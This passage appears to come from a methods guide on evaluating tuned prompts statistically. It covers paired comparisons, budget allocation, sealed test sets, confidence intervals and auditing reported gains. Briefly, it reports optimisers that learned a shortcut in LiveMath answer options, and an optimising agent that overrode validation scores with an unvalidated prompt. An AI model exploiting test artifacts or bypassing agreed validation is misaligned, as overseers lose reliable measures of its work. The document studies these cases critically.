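The most basic safeguard is to compare two prompts on the same tickets, which cancels much of the item variance. With the variances from the earlier example and one run per ticket, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 8.2 points on the same 50 tickets, compared with 9.2 on two different random sets of 50. With four runs per ticket, the standard errors fall to 4.1 and 5.7 points, so pairing helps more once repeated runs have reduced the run-to-run noise.

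A minimum margin prevents a search from replacing its current best prompt when a candidate's lead is trivial. The table shows how often a candidate would pass at different margins when both prompts are run on the same 50 tickets.

| Required lead | Equally good candidate, 1 run | Equally good candidate, 4 runs | Candidate 10 points better, 1 run | Candidate 10 points better, 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
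| More than 0 points | 50% | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% | 83% | 97% |
| 5 | 27% | 11% | 73% | 89% |
| 10 | 11% | 1% | 50% | 50% |

With one run, no margin works well. A 10-point margin accepts one in nine equally good candidates and rejects half of those that are truly 10 points better. With four runs, a 5-point margin is a reasonable compromise.

SkillOpt accepts an edit only if its validation score is strictly higher than the best so far. It lists failed edits to discourage the optimiser from proposing them again, so a good edit with one unlucky score may not get a second chance. On three of their benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite so that it raised its reference score only when an edit beat that score by at least 2 points. The validation sets had 39 to 70 items, so this margin is about one item.

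### When a lucky score protects a weak prompt

SkillOpt compares new candidates with a stored score, and GEPA does the same when it picks its final winner. If that score was high by luck, it keeps better prompts out. Suppose the current best prompt has a true accuracy of 70% but once scored 81%. A challenger with a true accuracy of 76% has only about a 20% chance of beating 81% in a single run. If the company reruns the current best prompt alongside the challenger, the challenger scores higher 77% of the time.

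In SkillOpt-Lite, Zeng and colleagues saw an ordinary candidate occasionally get a very high score, such as 80%. No later candidate could beat that score, and the search stalled within four rounds.

In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) deliberately store scores. Their optimiser keeps several prompts at a time, scores each new one once on the validation set and drops the leader only if another prompt scores higher. They prove that the leader's validation score therefore never falls. The proof relies only on how the search stores and compares scores, so it would hold even if every new prompt were worse than the first. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the winner's validation score is too high and report results from a separate test set.

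They store scores because rescoring can make a good prompt lose its place by bad luck. For a search that keeps four prompts and writes three new versions of each, they calculate that it would need 145 new examples per round to keep the chance of losing more than 20 points of true accuracy in a round below 5%. By the same formula, a 5-point limit would need about 2,300. These are worst-case figures, but the risk is real. Hu and Tang found something similar with fresh validation sets, where each new candidate gets another chance to win by luck.

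The company can avoid both problems by rerunning the current best prompt beside each challenger and requiring a minimum lead. The comparison should use only the new runs, because the score that first put the current best in the lead is probably too high.

### Sharing out a fixed budget

Testing every candidate equally often wastes rollouts on prompts that are clearly poor. Statisticians call the task of finding the best of several options with a limited number of trials *best-arm identification*, after the arms of slot machines. One standard method is *successive halving*, which tests all the candidates briefly, drops the worse half and spends more on the rest. With 16 ticket prompts and about 800 rollouts, it could go like this:

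| Round | Prompts left | New rollouts for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 192 |
| 2 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| 4 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

The last two prompts get 187 rollouts each instead of 50, which cuts the standard error of the difference between them from 8.2 points to 4.3. The first round is the weak point, because a prompt 10 points better than all the others would still land in the bottom half about one time in five when scored on 12 tickets.

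Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, share out rollouts more flexibly. HERO tunes prompts for writing database queries and Python functions. In each round, the optimiser proposes several new prompts, which then compete in a race on items that it did not use to write them:

1. Run the current prompt and all the new ones on a first group of items.
2. For each new prompt, calculate its average lead over the current one, item by item, and the standard error of that lead.
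3. Run the prompt with the largest lead on another group of items.
4. Find the rival with the highest optimistic estimate, meaning its lead plus a multiple of its standard error. If this estimate exceeds the minimum margin, give that rival another group too.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the result is clear or the budget runs out.
6. Replace the current prompt only if the leader's average lead exceeds the margin.

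After the last round, HERO picks its final prompt from the starting prompt and all the candidates that beat the margin. If there is enough data, it compares them on a third set of items, so that a prompt that won a race by luck is scored again on items that weren't used in that race.

Suppose four ticket prompts start with 10 tickets each, the margin is 4 points, and the optimistic estimate adds one standard error:

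| Prompt | Tickets fixed | Tickets broken | Lead | Standard error | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 20 points | 20 | 40 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −20 | 13 | −7 |

A gets 10 more tickets as the leader. B gets 10 more because its optimistic estimate is the highest among the rivals and exceeds 4. C can return if B does badly, but D gets no more rollouts.

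The first group of tickets must not be too small. If a new prompt gives the same results as the current one on the first 10 tickets, its lead and estimated standard error are both zero, and the race excludes it from then on. This would happen 31% of the time for two prompts that differ on five of the 50 tickets.

Lu and colleagues report that HERO's prompt tuning raised accuracy over the starting prompt by an average of 7.6 points on four benchmarks, more than the other prompt optimisers they tried. That gain is for the whole tuning method, which also uses execution results to diagnose mistakes, so it doesn't show how much the race contributed.

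### An agent that overruled the scores

An optimiser can also ignore the ranking. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs the whole search. It decides what to test and when, sees only average scores from the validation set, and chooses or writes the final prompt after reviewing everything it has learned.

On AIME, the agent tested 16 candidate prompts, then submitted a new one that it had never validated. It kept the strengths of the candidate with the best training score, added some specific fixes, and left out additions that the agent blamed for overfitting. The new prompt scored 52.0% on the test, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's understanding of what generalises was a more reliable guide than the scores.

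The result can't support that conclusion. The test had 150 attempts, five at each of 30 problems, so the percentages correspond to 78 and 74 correct answers. A gap of four answers would be less than half a standard error even if all 150 attempts were at separate problems, and repeating problems makes the evidence weaker. Detecting a true difference of this size would take about 5,500 separate problems for each prompt.

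The agent's handling of noise on HotpotQA is a better example. It reran validation on its best candidate and got a score 4.2 points lower. One would expect a drop after picking a candidate for its high score. The agent then decided to require "consistent improvements of 3–5 points" before believing a change was real.

If several ticket prompts have nearly the same score, staff can reasonably prefer the shortest or the one whose rules make the most sense. A new prompt that combines parts of them should go through the same comparison as any other candidate, because nobody knows whether those parts work together.

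### Settings for the ticket search

The company can do most of the comparing on the 50 feedback tickets it has set aside for choosing parents, and save the validation tickets for candidates that have already shown a lead. The optimiser should read only the other 100 feedback tickets, so that a candidate can't do well in these comparisons by copying answers. The 20 candidates that pass GEPA's three-ticket test can then compete in four batches of five:

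1. Run the current best four times on the 50 feedback tickets and each new candidate once.
2. Run the two best candidates three more times.
3. If the better of the two leads the current best by more than 5 points, run both prompts four times on the 50 validation tickets. Otherwise, go to the next batch.
4. Replace the current best only if the candidate also leads by more than 5 points on the validation tickets. Tell the optimiser only whether it did.

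This takes at most 4,840 rollouts, including the three-ticket tests, compared with 1,290 for GEPA's usual procedure. The number of rollouts falls sharply if response variance is low enough for one run per ticket. If the candidates barely differ in quality, as on AIME in the *p1* experiments, the company should improve the feedback instead.

An equally good candidate has about an 11% chance of passing step 4. Over four batches, the chance of accepting at least one is at most 38%. Raising the margin to 8 points would lower the four-batch chance to about 10%, but a candidate that is truly 10 points better would then pass only 69% of the time. The 5-point margin is probably the better choice, because accepting an equally good candidate does no harm in itself and one that is 5 points worse would pass less than 1% of the time. All these rates are somewhat too optimistic because they don't account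 for the prompts' fit to particular tickets.

The procedure also reveals less about the validation tickets. At most four candidates are tested on them instead of 20, so the search receives at most four yes-or-no replies. By the earlier worst-case formula, a validation score can then be off by at most 25 points, down from 42.

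## Running and reporting the final test

After the search, the company has one tuned prompt and 200 unused test tickets. It wants to know how much better the tuned prompt is than the starting prompt on tickets from new customers. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* calls touching the test set only once a golden rule that almost no one follows. The rule is easier to keep if staff make every decision about the test before they see a score.

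### Before anyone opens the test set

Staff write a short plan and store it with the manifest. It fixes:

- the two prompts and the test set, each identified by its hash
- the number of runs, here five of each prompt on every ticket
- the measure, which is the difference in accuracy averaged over the tickets
- the group that stays together in the analysis, which is the customer
- the treatment of failures, such as three retries after a server error and no credit for an unreadable answer
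- the smallest gain worth having

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends setting the threshold for success at the smallest improvement that would change the decision. If staff choose the threshold after seeing the result, they can call almost any gain a success.

They should then rehearse the whole test on 50 feedback tickets by comparing the starting prompt with itself. The measured difference should be close to zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of null test, with two samples from one model. A rehearsal also exposes crashes and parsing errors, which would otherwise give staff a reason to run the real test twice.

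### Comparing the prompts ticket by ticket

Running both prompts five times on 200 tickets takes 2,000 rollouts. Staff switch off the caches and alternate between the prompts, so that any change at the provider affects both. The two prompts also need identical tickets. Jarmak had to give up a planned paired comparison because, although the task names matched, one system received a modified copy of the code and the other received the original.

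For each ticket, staff subtract the starting prompt's success rate from the tuned prompt's. If the starting prompt gets a ticket right in two of five runs and the tuned prompt in all five, the difference is 60 percentage points. The estimated gain is the average of the 200 differences. If the starting prompt is right in 701 of its 1,000 runs and the tuned prompt in 766, the estimated gain is 6.5 percentage points.

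A confidence interval for the gain comes from resampling customers:

1. Draw 80 customers at random from the 80 in the test set, allowing repeats.
2. Average the differences over all the tickets from the customers drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages.
4. Take the 250th and 9,750th values as the ends of the 95% interval.

All the runs on a ticket stay together, as do all the tickets from a customer. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can resample whole groups like this. Miller gives a formula that needs no resampling. With d for a ticket's difference, d̄ for the average difference and n for the number of tickets:

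standard error = (1/n) × √( sum over customers of (sum of d − d̄ over that customer's tickets)² )

Ignoring groups of related questions can make a result look far too precise. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points for a single model's score when accounting for the grouping and 0.44 when ignoring it.

Lumer and colleagues resampled their 500 test tasks individually, although the tasks covered only 254 topics. Their conclusion still holds, because even if results for tasks on the same topic were perfectly correlated, the interval for their first run would widen by only about 40%, from 0.051–0.107 to roughly 0.04–0.12.

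### How precise the result is

With the response variance of 0.17 from the earlier example, two runs of the same prompt would disagree on about 68 of the 200 tickets. If a tuned prompt fixes 42 tickets and breaks 28 in a single run, its 7-point gain could therefore be luck. For m runs of each prompt on n tickets:

variance of the gain = (variance of the effect + 2 × response variance / m) / n

The "effect" is the change in a ticket's true success rate from one prompt to the other. If the effect is the same for every ticket, its variance is zero. One run then gives a standard error of √(0.34/200), or 4.1 points, and a 95% interval of about ±8 points. Five runs narrow the interval to ±3.6 points.

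Ticket difficulty largely cancels out in the difference, as in the earlier comparisons, so repeated runs help more here than for a single score. Going from one run to five narrows the interval by 55% for the difference and by 41% for a single score.

Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model answers every problem once and the analysis ignores the pairing, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

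In practice, a prompt helps some tickets more than others. The table adds this variation, assuming the effect has a standard deviation of 15 points. The last column also assumes the worst case for grouping, in which all of a customer's tickets share the same effect. Since 40 of the 80 customers sent two tickets and the other 40 sent three, this multiplies the variance of the effect by (40 × 2² + 40 × 3²) / 200, or 2.6.

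| Runs of each prompt | Response variance only | Effect differs between tickets | Customers' tickets share the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.1 points | ±8.3 | ±8.7 |
| 5 | ±3.6 | ±4.2 | ±4.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.1 | ±3.4 |

In the worst case, the company's 6.5-point gain has an interval from 1.6 to 11.4 points. The tuned prompt is very probably better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. A test this precise has an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of 7 points and about a 50% chance of confirming one of 5 points. If the smallest gain worth having were 3 points, the company would need about 1,100 test tickets.

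An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the prompts are equally good. If the result were 4 points with an interval from −1 to 9, the company could reasonably still use the tuned prompt, since it is probably better and switching takes little effort. It should then report that the test did not confirm the gain.

### A sealed test in HarnessBank

*HarnessBank* follows much of this procedure. An agent rewrote the harness around Qwen3.6-27B for seven benchmarks. For each benchmark, *HarnessBank* compared the harness that scored best on the training tasks with the original on sealed test tasks, with three attempts per task. It credited a gain only if the gain was at least 1.96 times its paired standard error. Six gains met this threshold, ranging from 9.2 to 15.4 points. The many comparisons during the search could not inflate these figures, because the choice of harness depended only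 on training scores.

The seventh gain, 5.1 points on SWE-bench, is four more successes in 78 attempts. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about −8 to +18 points. The developers attribute the weak result to "small-n noise, not overfitting", but the data can't distinguish the two, because the interval contains both zero and the 13.9 points the harness gained in training.

The weakest of the six credited gains, with a p-value of 0.033, is also less certain than it looks, because testing seven benchmarks gives seven chances of a false positive. Under Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, which *evalci* also offers, it would need a p-value below 0.025. The overall pattern still holds, because seven harnesses with no real benefit would almost never produce six significant gains.

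The developers also scored some other harnesses on the test tasks. On GDPval, a set of professional office tasks, a harness that had trailed in training gained 11.5 points, while the winner gained 9.2. They still reported the winner's figure, so it remains a fair estimate. If they had switched to the other harness, they would have needed new test tasks to measure its gain fairly.

### A better prompt or a better method

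A single test can show that one prompt beats the starting prompt, but it takes several optimisation runs to show that the optimiser would find an equally good prompt next time. That evidence matters if the company is deciding whether to tune its other prompts in the same way.

The three runs by Lumer and colleagues averaged a held-out gain of 0.107. Treating each run as one observation gives a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.171, more than twice as wide as the interval for the first run's prompt alone. All three runs used the same agent, tasks and settings, so even this wider interval doesn't account for the variation from using a different agent or new training data.

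With so few runs, the interval should use the t distribution, which means multiplying the standard error by 4.3 for three runs and 2.8 for five. Resampling is unreliable here. Jarmak cites an experiment by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) in which resampling fewer than ten runs gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Comparing two optimisers requires several runs of each. Jarmak also cites Reimers and Gurevych (2018), who compared single scores from two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons. Each test correctly compared two trained models, but it could not show whether the methods that produced them differed.

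*ESPO* (2026), which introduces a prompt optimiser, has better evidence than most. Over three runs of each method on seven benchmarks, ESPO scored 3.81 points higher than GEPA on average, with standard deviations of 1.16 and 1.81 points between runs. The 95% interval for the advantage, calculated from these figures, is roughly 0 to 7.5 points. ESPO is probably better in this setting, but by an uncertain amount.

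Counting how often each method passes a significance test is a poor way to compare methods. *HarnessBank* passed on four of five benchmarks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine passed on one. Both passed on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, with gains of 15.4 and 10.7 points respectively. The 4.7-point difference has a standard error of about 4 if the errors in the two gains are independent, and each method ran only one search.

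If the company wants to make a claim about its method, it can run five searches, reshuffling the customers between the feedback and validation sets each time, and score all five winners on the test set. It should report all five results, along with a baseline that had the same budget. It also has to decide which prompt to use before it sees those scores, or it will be choosing a prompt partly for its luck on the test set.

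### What a sealed test can miss

A sealed test can't expose a shortcut that works on every ticket in the collection. *Harness-Delta Attribution* reports such a shortcut in LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was the right answer all 21 times, and three optimisers learned to pick it. One tuned harness scored 60% on the test overall, but it got all 53 questions with this kind of option right and only 22 of the other 71.

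The company can look for such patterns by breaking the gain down by category and by obvious ticket features. If nearly all of the gain comes from tickets with one feature, someone should delete the rule responsible and rerun the prompt. The company can also look for these patterns using the reformatted copy of the tickets described earlier, which follows the approach of Zhu and colleagues.

Paraphrasing the prompt shows how much the gain depends on exact wording. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Nishanth Kumar suggests having a language model reword the prompt and reporting the new version's score beside the original's. Wording can matter a good deal. Jarmak reports that Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts on 53 tasks, most of them classification, and found a median spread in accuracy of 7.5 points.

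The starting prompt needs paraphrases too. Suppose the tuned prompt scores 76.6% but five paraphrases of it average 72%, while the starting prompt and its paraphrases all score about 70%. The 6.5-point gain may still be real for that exact prompt and model, but most of it could disappear when the provider updates the model. The analysis has to keep each ticket's results from all the paraphrases together, because they aren't independent.

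For tasks with free-text answers, tuning may have fitted the prompt to the judge's preferences. Regrading the saved answers from both prompts with a judge from another model family can test for this. Lumer and colleagues did so for 12 tasks, and the gain persisted.

The company should run these checks on the validation tickets first, while it can still change the prompt. Fifty tickets will reveal only large problems, so the plan can also include repeating the checks on the test tickets after the main result. Staff then report the outcomes, whatever they are.

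### Auditing a reported gain

Someone who has to judge another team's result can start from what looks odd about it.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The validation gain is much larger than the test gain | Selection optimism; overlap between feedback and validation items | Number of candidates and validation items; a rerun of both prompts on the validation items; shared customers or topics |
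| The prompt contains named facts | Memorised feedback items; leaked test items | A text search against all three sets; a rerun without the facts |
| The gain vanishes on a rerun | Lucky outputs; a changed model, judge or scorer | The manifests of both runs; new runs of both prompts side by side |
| The test score rose over several reports | People used the test results to choose changes | The log of test runs; a comparison on new items |
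| The interval is surprisingly narrow | Repeated runs counted as separate items; ignored groups | The number of independent customers or topics |

Some gap between validation and test is normal. Across 17 tuned prompts, Mitra and Mahmud found an average gain of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, three each got one fewer question right on the test.

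Rerunning the validation items helps explain a larger gap. Suppose a team recorded a gain of 14 points on validation and 5 on the test. If new runs on the same validation items show a gain of 8, lucky outputs in the original run explain about 6 points of the 9-point gap. The other 3 could come from overfitting to those items or from chance. If the new runs still show a gain of 14, the auditor should look for text or customers that the feedback and validation sets share.

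A rising test score may reflect a better prompt, so it doesn't prove misuse. The auditor has to find out whether anyone saw one test result before making the next change. If nobody kept a log, only a test on new items can show whether the improvement is real.

Many reports give two scores and no interval. Wang's rule of thumb for this case is that when two models answer the same questions once each, the standard error of their difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For a rise from 80% to 84% on 200 items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, so the 4-point gain is within the margin of ±5.5 points. The rule ignores groups and can understate the standard error. For the ticket example, with a starting accuracy of 70%, it gives 3.2 points instead of 4.1.

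Published confidence intervals may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### When the test set has influenced a choice

Suppose the tuned prompt gains only 2 points on the test, and a manager asks for another attempt. Staff rewrite one rule and score the new version on the same 200 tickets. They do this once more and keep the best of the three versions, which means they have used the test tickets as validation data. If all three versions are equally good and each has one run, response variance alone will make the best one look about 2.5 points better than it is.

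To repair this, the company can:

1. Relabel the 200 tickets as validation data in the manifest, and relabel every score from them in earlier reports.
2. Collect new tickets from customers who appear in none of the existing sets, and have staff label them without seeing either prompt's answers.
3. Finish all changes to the prompt, using the old test tickets for comparisons if that helps.
4. Write a new plan and run the test once on the new tickets.

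The old test tickets are still useful for validation, where a set of 250 tickets is far better than one of 50. The new test set can be smaller than the old one. With five runs of each prompt, 100 tickets from 40 customers give an interval of about ±7 points in the worst case from the table. If new tickets arrive slowly, the company could split its 200 test tickets into two sealed halves at the start, but the first test would then have this wider interval.

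A smaller leak may not require a new test set. If a log shows that the optimiser read one test ticket, staff can remove all of that customer's tickets from the test for both prompts, as long as they do this before seeing any test scores. If they can't tell which tickets leaked, they need a new set.

Until new tickets are available, the company can report the best version's score as a validation result and state how many versions it tried.

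### What to report

A reader should be able to tell what the company tested, how it found the prompt and how often anyone used the test set. For the tickets, the report would include:

- **Result:** accuracy rose from 70.1% to 76.6%, a gain of 6.5 points with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 11.4.
- **Test:** five runs of each prompt on 200 tickets from 80 customers, with the interval based on resampling customers.
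- **Scope:** new customers writing about the current products, and one tuned prompt rather than the optimiser in general.
- **Prompts:** the full text of both.
- **Models and settings:** exact versions, temperature, judge and scoring code. In *VERSE* (2026), ten harnesses tuned for one model gave almost no average gain on coding tasks when another model used them.
- **Data:** the size of each set, the rule for splitting customers and the search for near-duplicates.
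- **Access:** what the optimiser could read, and what it learned from each validation run.
- **Search:** the number of optimisation runs, candidates and rollouts, and any edits that people made by hand.
- **Validation gain:** the figure for the chosen prompt, so that readers can see the gap.
- **Use of the test set:** the date and purpose of every run on it, including failed runs and runs of other prompts.
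- **Changes in both directions:** how many tickets improved and how many got worse, by category.
- **Other checks:** the results for paraphrases, reformatted tickets and any second judge, including unfavourable ones.
- **Running cost:** tokens and time per ticket for both prompts. The winning prompt in Lumer and colleagues' first run used 32% more tokens per question than the starting prompt.
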